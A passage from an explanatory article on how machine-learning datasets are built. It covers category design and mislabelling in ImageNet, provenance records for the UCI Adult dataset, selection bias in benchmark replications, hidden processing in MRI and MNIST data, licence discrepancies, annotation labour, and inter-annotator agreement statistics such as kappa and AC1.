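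The repository's page discloses the merger, but the published labels are only "edible" and "poisonous", and Högberg and colleagues point out that the record of which mushrooms had unknown edibility has not survived. Without that record, nobody can tell how many published results would change if the two categories were kept separate. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Secondary Mushroom Dataset*, a successor with 61,069 hypothetical mushrooms from 173 species, also merges unknown edibility with "poisonous".

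Keeping "unknown" as a third value would have taken almost no extra work, and users who wanted two categories could easily have merged the three. Fine categories are generally better than coarse ones for the same reason, since users cannot split a coarse label afterwards. But annotators have to be able to apply the finer distinctions. In ImageNet, Luccioni and Rolnick found that 15.5 per cent of images were mislabelled in categories that name a single species, compared with 9.2 per cent in categories that cover several.

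### Bad definitions and bad labelling

Overall, the experts judged 12.3 per cent of ImageNet's wildlife images to be wrong. In 16 categories at least half the images were wrong, and in five the figure was 90 per cent or more. It is tempting to blame the vague and overlapping definitions for this, but many of the worst categories are perfectly well defined:

| Category | Images wrong | What most of the wrong images show |
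|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the Eurasian species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |

The first category includes the scientific name *Mustela nigripes*, which identifies the species unambiguously. The species is endangered and active at night, so there are few photographs of it. The search engines probably returned pictures of pet ferrets, and annotators without specialist knowledge accepted them. This is a failure of collection and labelling, and a better definition would have done little to prevent it.

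The kit fox and the leaf beetle are less clear-cut. Biologists define both precisely, but the names are misleading because "kit" is also the word for any young fox, and many other beetles sit on leaves. Dataset makers can easily catch this problem by searching for a category's name before they adopt it and checking the results.

Comparing birds with reptiles also suggests that the two faults are largely separate. The experts found 19 per cent of the bird categories and 20 per cent of the reptile categories unclear, but 7 per cent of the bird images were mislabelled, compared with 27 per cent of the reptile images. The groups are small, with 57 and 35 categories, and overlaps were somewhat more common among the reptiles, but the difference in errors is much too large for unclear definitions alone to explain. Luccioni and Rolnick consider the annotators' inexperience the most likely main cause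 of wrong labels, and most people probably know birds better than snakes.

The error count depends partly on the definitions, however. The experts had to decide what "cricket" meant before they could call a picture's label wrong. When the experts were evenly split on an image, Luccioni and Rolnick counted the original label as correct. A vague definition can even reduce the number of errors, because more pictures fit it.

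The distinction matters most when somebody tries to repair the dataset. A new annotator can move an egret from "crane" to ImageNet's category for that species, but even an expert can't choose a single correct label for an African elephant with tusks, because both "tusker" and "African elephant" are correct. Many of the misidentified animals belong to species that have no category in ImageNet, so the maintainers would have to replace those pictures.

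### Categories for people

Experts could count the mistakes because biologists broadly agree on what a black-footed ferret is, but many of ImageNet's categories for people have no comparable standard. Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* describes the full ImageNet database, which had more than 2,800 categories under "person". Some were occupations and hobbies, such as "cheerleader" and "hairdresser". Others were races and nationalities, judgements of character such as "hypocrite", or slurs. A photograph of a woman asleep on an aeroplane had the label "snob", and one of a child in sunglasses had the label "failure, loser".

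Crawford and Paglen argue that a dataset of labelled images contains political assumptions at three levels: the overall scheme, the individual categories and the label on each picture. They illustrate this with JAFFE, a 1998 dataset of ten Japanese women making facial expressions. Its scheme assumes that emotions are visible in faces, and its categories assume that there are six important emotions and a neutral state. The label on a particular picture describes a woman as angry, although she was acting in a laboratory.

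A simple way to partly fix the last of these problems is to call the category "posing as angry". An annotator can reasonably judge from the picture and the circumstances whether someone is doing that. A model trained on such labels could still recognise posed expressions, but its makers would have less excuse for selling it as a detector of feelings.

Critics of ImageNet complain that some labels are insulting and, separately, that many name things a photograph cannot show. The label "debtor", for example, is fairly polite, but a person's debts are not visible in a photograph.

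ImageNet's creators later filtered its categories for people by having crowd workers judge each category's "safety" (whether it was offensive) and "imageability" (how well a picture could represent it). This reduced 2,832 categories to 158.

Luccioni and Crawford examined the filtered version and found that many problematic images and categories remained. Their deeper objection is to "automated essentialism", the practice of sorting human identity into a fixed number of categories by appearance alone. On this view, shortening the list and removing offensive categories does not fix the main fault.

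Critics have a good case against using imageability as a test. People may find a category easy to picture because they share a stereotype of it, in which case a high score is a reason for caution. The objection is weaker for categories that describe equipment or activity. The 1,000-category benchmark has only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. An annotator can see a diver's mask and air tank without assuming anything about who the diver is. "Bridegroom" is more doubtful, since an annotator has to infer a man's role from a suit and a flower.

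The benchmark's short list also limits how much the wider database can have affected ordinary ImageNet models. Crawford and Paglen acknowledge that researchers mostly used ImageNet to recognise objects. Their website, ImageNet Roulette, labelled visitors' photographs using a model trained only on the categories for people. It convincingly showed what such training produces, but it isn't evidence that companies had deployed similar models. The complaint about the dataset itself doesn't depend on deployment, because ImageNet's makers had published insulting labels on photographs of real people who had never agreed to take part.

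Auditing is a strong reason to include some categories for people in a dataset. Nobody can check whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with one ethnic group than another without recording which group each person belongs to. Annotators don't have to guess the group from a face, because the dataset's makers can ask the people in the pictures to describe themselves. This is slower and more expensive than collecting photographs from search engines, and it requires consent, but it gives the label a much clearer meaning.

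### When to settle the scheme

Makers also have to decide when to stop changing the categories. *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels* (2021), by Michael Muller and colleagues, studies teams in which subject experts assign the labels. It distinguishes principled, iterative and improvisational design, which broadly correspond to labels fixed in advance, planned revisions and unplanned changes. In a passage that Högberg and colleagues quote, Muller's team describe labels as "malleable, changeable, and negotiable depending on who is applying them".

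The main advantage of principled design is consistency. Every annotator judges every item by the same definitions, and two teams that use the same scheme can compare results. Fixing the labels early also removes the temptation to look at a model's mistakes and then merge the categories it confuses to report a better score. Barrett and colleagues avoided misleading readers about their Mars terrain results by publishing scores for both the full list of categories and the groups. The weakness of principled design is that the scheme may contain errors that nobody notices until the work is done. ImageNet's makers took their definitions from an established catalogue of English words and inherited the duplicate sand viper category from it.

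Iterative design suits tasks whose difficult cases are hard to foresee. The crater project used a small version of it. Its four reviewers judged the same 50 or so candidates and discussed every disagreement before dividing up the rest. However, each change affects earlier work. If a team redefines a category after labelling 600 of 1,000 items, it has to recheck the relevant items among the 600 or publish a dataset that mixes two definitions.

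Some projects can't avoid improvising after labelling has begun. A client may change the requirements, or an annotator may discover that "cricket" has two meanings. A team that refuses to adapt will then produce consistent labels for the wrong task. But improvised changes leave little trace, so a later user may mistake a change in the rules for a change in the data. A dated note of each decision, along with the version of the scheme each annotator used, would let that user tell the difference.

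## Collecting the items and recording where they came from

After setting its categories, a team collects items to label. Where it finds them and how it processes them before labelling can change a model's score as much as the categories do. Later users can allow for this only if the team records the dataset's *provenance*: where the items and labels came from, who handled them, and how.

*Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira, 2026) distinguishes provenance from ordinary metadata. Metadata describes a file as it is now, including its size and format, while provenance describes how it got that way. For example, an image's metadata might include its width of 28 pixels, while its provenance would include the fact that somebody shrank it from 128 pixels and the method they used.

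A team can record provenance for the whole dataset, for each source, or for each item. Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 chest scans from four hospitals. A note on the whole dataset might name the hospitals and the year. If one hospital withdraws its permission, the team needs to know which scans came from there. If a single patient withdraws consent, only a record for each item will identify the scans to delete.

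### One dataset's record

The UCI Adult dataset shows what a usable provenance record should contain and how easily parts of it go missing. It is a table of data on 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics extracted it from US Census Bureau data.

| Field | Entry for Adult |
|---|---|
| Origin | A supplement to the 1994 Current Population Survey |
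| Date | Survey from 1994, donated to the UCI repository in May 1996 |
| Method | Household survey by the Census Bureau |
| Licence or consent | CC BY 4.0 on one site, CC0 on another |
| Transformations | Four filters, then income reduced to "over $50,000" or not |
| Parent datasets | The survey file |

Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, a copy of the data with the original description, lists the exact filters used to select people. They had to be over 16, have an income above $100, work at least some hours a week and have a survey weight above 1. (The weight is roughly the number of people in the population that a respondent represents.) But the description gives the origin only as the "1994 Census bureau database", which could refer to several of the Bureau's products.

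Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, identified the survey file that Adult came from. The documentation of a related dataset pointed them to the survey supplement, which had more than 400 candidate variables. For each of Adult's 15 columns they picked a candidate, translated its codes, and accepted it only if every row of Adult still had an exact match in the survey. They matched 13 columns exactly and a fourteenth, native country, very closely. The survey weight had no exact match, so they could not apply the filter based on it, and their reconstruction has 49,531 rows, slightly more than Adult. Most of this work would have been unnecessary if Adult's documentation had named the survey file in 1996.

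The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records in 2013, called PROV. In PROV, an *entity* is a thing with a history, such as a file. An *activity* uses entities or produces new ones, and an *agent* is a person or organisation with some responsibility for what happened. Adult's history looks like this:

- The survey file is an entity, *attributed to* an agent, the Census Bureau.
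- The extraction is an activity. It *used* the survey file and was *associated with* Kohavi and Becker, who *acted on behalf of* Silicon Graphics.
- Adult is another entity. It was *generated by* the extraction and *derived from* the survey file.

Anyone who changes the dataset can extend the provenance chain. A copy on the data-sharing site OpenML, Kohavi and Becker's *adult* (2014), has a warning that it is not the original because somebody grouped some of the numerical values into ranges. A full PROV record would add the grouping as an activity, with the person who did it and the boundaries they chose. The old UCI notes reproduced in University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset* include a warning, next to the date of receipt, that "databases may change over time without name change!"

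The chain also helps people trace faults, since a dataset built from an older one inherits its wrong labels. But PROV only gives people a consistent way to record the history, so a record can be valid and still be wrong, as it would have been if Kohavi and Becker had entered the wrong survey.

### How selection changes a score

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's published collection procedure to find out whether models that scored well on an old test set would score equally well on a new one made the same way. They also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images.

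"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" describes how a team built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original collection methods. For CIFAR-10, the team drew 2,000 images from the larger collection its makers had used, matching the original mix of search keywords. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, the team gathered photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr that had been uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Mechanical Turk workers checked these in grids, as they had for the original dataset. At least ten workers judged each image, and an image's *selection frequency* is the share of those workers who accepted it.

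The team mixed some of the original ImageNet images into the grids to estimate selection frequencies for the old test set too. It then chose ten new images per category to match the distribution of selection frequencies among that category's old images. If 40 per cent of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would too.

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet:

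| Model | Original test set | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Best model on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model slipped to third place, behind rivals with almost identical scores, and AlexNet kept its rank exactly. On ImageNet, a simple formula predicted the new accuracy well:

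new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80 per cent on the old images would therefore score about 68.6 on the new ones, and a model that scored 70 would score about 57.5. The better model's lead would grow slightly, from 10 points to 11.1.

This counts against the most obvious explanation, which is that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images. Later models had more opportunity for such tuning, so they should have lost more accuracy, but they lost less. Chance could account for about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they tested the idea by selecting images from the same Flickr pool under three different rules:

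| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original distribution | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team checked all three sets by hand and removed incorrect images, so wrong labels are unlikely to explain the differences. Yet the choice of rule changed the average score by about 14 points, roughly the difference between the scores of the weakest and strongest neural networks developed after AlexNet.

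The matched set had about the same average selection frequency as the original (0.73 against 0.71), so it should have been about as easy, yet accuracy dropped. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

They explain the problem with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks out the fair coins that landed heads every time. These match the rigged coins on the recorded flips, but another ten flips would show the difference. Ten workers' votes are a similarly noisy measure of how easy an image is. ImageNet's makers had already filtered their images for quality, while the Flickr pool contained many doubtful ones. A high score was therefore more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr image than for an ImageNet one.

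In a simplified version of their mathematical model, with *n* workers judging each image, a share *n* ÷ (*n* + 4) of the rebuilt test set resembles ImageNet and the rest resembles the unfiltered pool. That share is 71 per cent with ten workers and 91 per cent with forty, so adding workers reduces the bias, but no finite number removes it.

Engstrom and colleagues then had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2 per cent for the original images and 80.7 per cent for the replacements, so the replacements were harder. After correcting for this, the team estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 point drop remained unexplained. The rest could come from other differences between the images or from tuning to the old test set.

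The correction changes the explanation for the drop but not the ranking of models, and it makes accuracy look even more sensitive to selection. A difference of under five points in selection frequency accounts for about eight points of accuracy. The correction also shows why a provenance record should include the number of votes behind each accepted item, since a later team can't otherwise tell how noisy the original selection was.

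### Web crawlers

For web text, much of the selection happens before any filter runs. A crawler is a program that starts from known web addresses, downloads the pages and follows their links. It can't fetch everything, so its operator needs a rule for which pages to visit next and how often to return. A page that few others link to may never enter the collection.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover new pages or which pages they prioritise. Research on other crawlers suggests that the rules for finding and prioritising pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The companies' collections may therefore have a similar bias, but outsiders can't measure it without knowing the rules. California and the European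 Union now require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary that lists "publicly available internet sources" doesn't show how a crawler chose them.

A useful record of a crawl includes the starting addresses, the dates, the rule for ordering pages and the sites that refused access. Without it, a user who finds few pages in Welsh can't tell whether the crawler missed others or a language filter later removed them.

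### Processing that nobody wrote down

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies, which form a grid with coarse shapes at its centre and fine detail towards its edges. Software turns the grid into a picture. Measuring the whole grid is slow, so researchers develop methods that reconstruct the picture from part of it. They need complete raw grids to do this well, and these are scarce because, as *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* explains, scans are long and costly. Finished pictures are far easier to find, so some researchers download those instead and run the calculation backwards to produce an artificial grid.

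Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* how earlier processing of scanner pictures can mislead researchers. Many commercial scanners enlarge a picture by surrounding the grid of measurements with zeros before converting it into a picture. A researcher who converts the enlarged picture back gets a bigger grid, with the real measurements in the middle. Experiments usually sample the middle more densely than the edges, so a method receives a larger share of the real measurements than the nominal percentage, and its task is easier than it looks. With the common doubling in size, a method that nominally receives 17 per cent of the grid receives 24 or 38 per cent of the real measurements, depending on how strongly the sampling favours the middle.

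To measure the effect, the team applied the hidden steps to raw knee scans. Doubling the grid made the error look 26 to 42 per cent smaller across three reconstruction methods. JPEG compression had a similar effect. The default setting lowered one method's measured error by 30 per cent because the reference picture had been compressed in the same way, though the results looked much the same to the eye.

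The team also tested a neural network that had been trained on the enlarged data, and it performed 47 per cent worse on data without the added zeros. Högberg and colleagues cite this as a fall on newly collected scans, but Shimron and colleagues compared two versions of the same test set. Only the processing differed between the versions, which makes its effect easier to isolate, but the test doesn't show how the network would perform on another hospital's patients. The team measured the quality of the reconstructed pictures, not the accuracy of diagnoses.

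Some researchers argue that processed data is good enough for comparing methods, and Shimron and colleagues accept that this is sometimes true. But papers also report how much faster a scan could be, and readers compare that figure across papers. A team using processed data could report a tenfold speed-up that is really only twofold, and a more careful team using raw data would then struggle to publish an honest result. The experiments don't establish how many published results have this fault, although Shimron and colleagues did find signs of added zeros in public databases.

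MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits that its makers shrank to 28 × 28 pixels. The published description of its processing wasn't detailed enough to repeat the work. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) describes an attempt to rebuild MNIST from the original scans. Léon Bottou had joined the MNIST project in 1994, just after its completion. According to the description, the makers fitted each digit into a 20 × 20 pixel box and centred it in the final image, but the description omits how they cropped the scans, removed specks or rounded the position of the centre. Following the procedure for choosing training digits gave one zero too many and one eight too few.

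Yadav and Bottou filled the gaps by comparing their digits with the real ones, adjusting the procedure and trying again. An unusual resampling method in an old piece of software gave them a vital clue. They found that the extra zero was a duplicate the makers had removed without mentioning it, and that a rounding error had left MNIST's digits half a pixel off centre on average. A model trained on properly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test, so a user who follows the description correctly would be at a disadvantage.

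The reconstruction also recovered 50,000 test digits that the dataset's makers had prepared but never distributed. These are a better check on the effects of reusing a test set than the new ImageNet photographs, because they came from the same original collection. One well-known network made errors on 0.82 per cent of the standard test digits and 1.08 per cent of the recovered ones. Almost every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking was nearly identical and the best model stayed the best. Using the same test set for 25 years had made results look somewhat better than they should have, but much less so than many researchers feared.

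### Adult's second career

Even the reason for creating the Adult dataset is uncertain. Högberg and colleagues, citing a 2025 account by Kohavi, say that its makers wanted to demonstrate a data visualiser. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes it as a resource for benchmarking algorithms on socially relevant data. Kohavi is well placed to know, but he was recalling events from almost 30 years earlier, and he also used the dataset in a 1996 paper on classification. A sentence in the original record stating the dataset's purpose would have settled the question.

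Neither account mentions research on algorithmic fairness, the use that made Adult famous. Ding and colleagues trace this use to a 2009 paper, which used the dataset partly because it records sex and race. By 2021 more than 300 fairness papers had used it. A detail that hardly mattered in a visualiser became important once researchers were using the dataset to study how models treat different groups.

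That detail is the $50,000 threshold. The median US income in 1994 was $26,000, so the threshold was high, and it was much higher relative to some groups' incomes than to others':

| Group | Share of US population group below $50,000 | Accuracy of a simple model on Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% |

The model appears to work best for the two groups that such systems usually serve worse, but its high accuracy there largely reflects how few people in these groups earned more than $50,000. A program that always predicted "under $50,000" would also be right for nearly nine in ten of them.

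Because the survey file contains actual incomes, Ding and colleagues could move the income threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and repeat standard fairness experiments. One common criterion requires a model to predict a high income equally often for each group. Satisfying it reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, the threshold used in Adult. A researcher who used only Adult would therefore underestimate the loss of accuracy at many other thresholds. Nobody could have run this test with Adult alone, because its makers had discarded the exact incomes.

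Ding and colleagues offered replacements built from newer Census Bureau surveys, covering five prediction tasks, every state and the years 2014 to 2018. Results differed greatly between states, and a model trained on one state's data could do better or worse in another, with no obvious pattern. Even a well-documented national dataset may be a poor guide to a particular place. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) reports that fairness studies still commonly rely on Adult and a few other datasets with known faults.

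### Missing and mistaken licences

Copying can change a dataset's stated licence as well as its contents. The UCI repository's page for *Adult* (Becker and Kohavi, 1996) lists the licence as CC BY 4.0, which requires users to credit the creators. The copy on Hugging Face lists CC0, which waives that requirement. A company that checks only one page may reach the wrong conclusion about whether it must credit the creators.

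The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers, looked for such discrepancies in more than 1,800 text datasets. In *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the datasets back to their creators and sources, recorded the licence at each step, and compared these licences with the ones shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 per cent of the time, and their error rate was above 50 per cent.

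The initiative's 2025 study, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video*, covered nearly 4,000 public datasets released between 1990 and 2024. It found that since 2019 dataset makers had drawn mainly on web crawls, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80 per cent of the source content in widely used ones carried restrictions on commercial use. This happens because a maker can attach a permissive licence to a collection without having obtained equally permissive terms from the sources, and users can see the conflict only if there is a record for each source.

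The study also found that the number of languages and countries covered by the datasets had grown, but that their relative representation had not improved significantly since 2013. Adding a small dataset in a new language increases the number of languages but does little to balance the amount of data across them.

### Attaching the record to the data

A provenance record in a separate file is easy to lose. Vonderhaar and colleagues propose putting the record inside each image file, in a structured text format called JSON-LD that links terms to shared definitions. The record can include the image's origin, the name and date of each transformation, and later revisions. An image's history can then stay with it if someone moves it to a new dataset.

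Vonderhaar and colleagues' demonstration used one synthetic image of two dogs in a park. The embedded record includes the image generator's name and version, the prompt and the random seed, so another person would have a good chance of recreating the picture. It also wrongly names the picture "image_of_person", which shows that an embedded record can be inaccurate. They filled in the details by hand and acknowledge that storing and searching them for hundreds of thousands of images could be difficult. Embedded records can also be lost, because many programs discard such information when they resave an image.

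*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes Apache Sourcelume, an open-source project that keeps dataset records in a public registry. Each dataset gets a permanent identifier and a machine-readable entry for its origin, licence and chain of custody. The project has tested the format on the Danish training corpus DFM Mímir. A second type of record lets a model's producer list the datasets used in training and how much text came from each. The producer marks the list "complete", "partial" or "undisclosed".

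Unlike a paragraph in a paper, Sourcelume lets other people look up a claim by its identifier and compare it with the source's own record. A program could then easily find two entries that give different licences for the same dataset, as with Adult. Sourcelume does not check whether a producer's claims are true, so a person would still have to work out which licence was right.

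## Assigning labels and measuring agreement

Once a team has its categories and items, it must decide who will assign the labels, what instructions they will follow, how many people will judge each item, and how to settle disagreements. Spending more on one of these leaves less for the others. A team that can pay for 3,000 judgements can label 3,000 items once or 1,000 items three times, and a medical specialist's judgement costs far more than a crowd worker's.

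### Who labels, and who instructs them

Crowd workers let the ImageNet team check millions of pictures, but they also accepted pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets. Specialists are less likely to make that kind of mistake, but they don't always agree with each other. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma* (2025) reports on a panel of pathologists who reviewed 792 cases of melanoma and related growths. The whole panel gave the same diagnosis in 53.5 per cent of cases, and at least five members agreed in 90.9 per cent. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas, an early form of the disease. The panel also disagreed with the local pathologist in 14.9 per cent of cases and with the dermatologist in 33.5 per cent. Labels taken straight from hospital records would therefore produce a noticeably different dataset from labels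 assigned by a panel.

Companies that need many labels often hire an outsourcing firm. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two such firms in 2019. A firm in Buenos Aires employed about 200 people, mainly from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid its annotators $1.70 an hour. A smaller firm in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them per picture or per annotation. The researchers conducted 24 interviews with annotators and managers at these firms, managers at larger ones, and staff of a Berlin company that buys labelled images.

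In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled photographs of people for a face recognition system on mobile phones. The client sent the instructions in a short email. Annotators drew a box around each face and recorded the person's sex, an age band and one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The list had no label for people from the Middle East, where the annotators came from. Yet they found the work easy, and the annotator who managed the project couldn't recall anyone asking a question. He said the email contained everything they needed, although he remembered the adult age band as starting at 15 when the email said 16.

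In an unusual project in Buenos Aires, annotators had to choose the categories themselves as they counted and classified the vehicles in a video of a petrol station. They wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category, and they tried to guess what the client would want. Giving each annotator a single type of vehicle to count saved time, but nobody could check the counts because the client would not pay for a second opinion.

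At both firms, annotators who were unsure usually asked someone senior instead of comparing answers with one another. In Buenos Aires, a question could pass from a reviewer to a team leader, then to a quality analyst and finally to the client. The founder of the Sofia firm said of clients, "we usually obey everything that they say". Miceli and colleagues conclude that clients' instructions and interests shaped the labels more than the annotators' own views did.

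Much of the earlier research looked for the source of biased labels in the annotators. Plank cites studies that connect variation in labels with annotators' demographic and cultural backgrounds. Both annotators and the instructions they receive can bias labels, because tasks differ in how much they leave to the annotator's judgement. A client's rule for grading scratches on a car leaves little room for personal views, while the question "Is this comment toxic?" leaves a lot unless the instructions define toxicity closely.

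The fieldwork can't show how many labels would change under different instructions. Miceli and colleagues watched people work but did not compare different people's labels, and they chose firms with clear hierarchies because they expected to trace decisions more easily there. To find out whether changing the annotators or the instructions alters more labels, a team could have two groups of annotators label the same items under each of two sets of instructions.

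### Kappa, alpha and AC1

Teams often check their labelling by having two or more annotators judge the same items and calculating how often they agree. The plain percentage can be flattering. If two people each answer "yes" 95 times in 100 without looking at the items, they will still agree about 90 per cent of the time. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, most of which have the same form:

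corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Cohen's kappa*, *Krippendorff's alpha* and *Gwet's AC1* estimate chance agreement differently, and their estimates can be very far apart. Suppose two annotators read 100 online comments and answer "Is this comment acceptable?" for each one.

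| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: yes | 90 | 5 |
| First annotator: no | 5 | 0 |

They agree on 90 comments, so the raw agreement is 0.90. For kappa, chance agreement is the agreement that two people would reach if each kept their own rate of "yes" and "no" but handed out the labels at random. Each annotator said "yes" to 95 comments:

chance agreement = (0.95 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.905

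kappa = (0.90 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) = −0.05

Alpha pools everyone's labels, which here gives 190 "yes" labels and 10 "no" labels. Two labels drawn at random match about 90.5 per cent of the time, so alpha is also about −0.05. Alpha has the advantage of allowing for any number of annotators. As *Similarity corpus on microbial transcriptional regulation* notes, it also works with ordered and numerical labels as well as categories, and can cope with missing labels.

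Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from a different idea of chance. He argues that people agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that annotators guess only some of the time. A guess between two labels matches the other person's label half the time. Nobody can observe which labels are guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the annotators use the two labels. His formula is 4 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of "yes" labels. It gives 1 if the labels split evenly and 0 if they are all the same. Here it gives 0.19, and half of that is the chance agreement:

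AC1 = (0.90 − 0.095) ÷ (1 − 0.095) = 0.89

The annotators said "yes" to nearly everything. Kappa and alpha therefore put chance agreement so high that the observed 90 per cent is no better than chance. Gwet's formula, AC1, treats the same imbalance as evidence that the annotators rarely guessed, so it counts almost all of their agreement as genuine. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that AC1's chance agreement can never exceed 0.5, however lopsided the labels are. We cannot tell from the answers alone which interpretation is right, because they would look the same whether the annotators read carefully or clicked "yes" out of habit.

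Which statistic is more informative depends on what the labels are for. Each annotator rejected five comments, but they never rejected the same one. If the dataset is meant to train a filter for unacceptable comments, kappa is more informative, because AC1 is 0.89 even though the annotators did not agree on a single comment the filter should catch. If the team only needs a stock of acceptable comments, the 90 joint approvals matter more and AC1 is the better summary. Kappa is also unstable when one label is this rare. If the annotators had still rejected five comments each but agreed on one of them, kappa would have risen to 0.16, while AC1 would have moved only from 0.89 to 0.91.

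Gwet objects that kappa depends on how common each answer is, even if the annotators' skill stays the same. His formulas make this easy to check. Take two annotators who each judge 90 per cent of comments correctly, whether the comment is acceptable or not, and who make their mistakes independently:

| Comments that are truly unacceptable | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
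| 5% | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.76 |

The fall in kappa is justified, even though neither the annotators' accuracy nor their raw agreement has changed. When only 5 per cent of comments are unacceptable, each annotator rejects 14 comments in every 100, and on average only 4.5 of those deserve it. A rejection is now much less likely to be correct, and kappa falls accordingly while AC1 rises. Gwet's evidence that AC1 is less biased than its rivals also relies on a model in which annotators are always right unless they are guessing, but real annotators can be confidently wrong.

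Many papers describe the statistics in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* lists them, from "poor" for values of 0 or less to "almost perfect" for values above 0.8, and adds that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. On this scale, the agreement about the 100 comments would be poor by kappa but almost perfect by AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the bands to AC1, because its values are not comparable with kappa's. Dataset makers can avoid the problem by publishing the table of answers, so that readers can calculate whichever statistic they need.

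### Agreement is not correctness

None of these statistics measures whether the labels are correct. If every item has a single right answer, at least one annotator must be wrong whenever two disagree. Two annotators who disagree on 10 of 100 items have therefore assigned at least 10 wrong labels out of 200, an average error rate of at least 5 per cent. Their error rate could be much higher, because both could be wrong about all 90 items on which they agreed.

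People who follow the same faulty instructions tend to make the same mistakes. The annotators in Sofia might have agreed closely about which faces were "Latino", but that would mainly show that they had learned to apply the client's list in the same way. High agreement is still useful evidence that the instructions are clear enough to follow consistently. To find out whether the labels are right, a team needs a check from outside the annotation process, such as a laboratory test or a better-informed reviewer.

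Collecting more votes has a similar limit. If three annotators work independently and each is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance of labelling a difficult item correctly, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. Voting therefore reinforces any mistake that most annotators share.

### Settling disagreements

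Many benchmarks use a majority vote to choose one label per item. A more elaborate method, Dawid–Skene, estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives the more reliable ones greater weight. Kucharski points out in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* that this method still assumes a single underlying label. The alternative is to keep the whole spread of answers.

Plank argues for keeping the range of labels that annotators give. If someone asks whether everything is OK and a friend replies "I'm just mad at my agent", annotators can reasonably differ over whether the reply means yes or no. Plank distinguishes such human label variation from errors, such as slips of attention, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that only one view can be right. A single label is fine for a question like whether a picture contains a bird, but one earlier study that Plank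 cites found plausible variation in at least 20 per cent of its data.

Plank therefore asks dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels, at least for part of the dataset, and background information about the annotators where they can do so responsibly. Researchers could then compare a model's confidence with the spread of human answers. Suppose six annotators in ten call a comment toxic. A majority vote records "toxic", and a model gets full credit for that answer whether it is 55 or 99 per cent confident. If the model is instead scored against the spread of answers, the ideal confidence is 60 per cent.

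Four dissenting votes may represent four defensible readings or four careless clicks, and the votes alone don't show which. Plank accepts that separating errors from meaningful variation is an open problem. Lau and co-authors, in later work on training and evaluating models with data containing such disagreement, write that it is still unclear which methods perform best in which settings.

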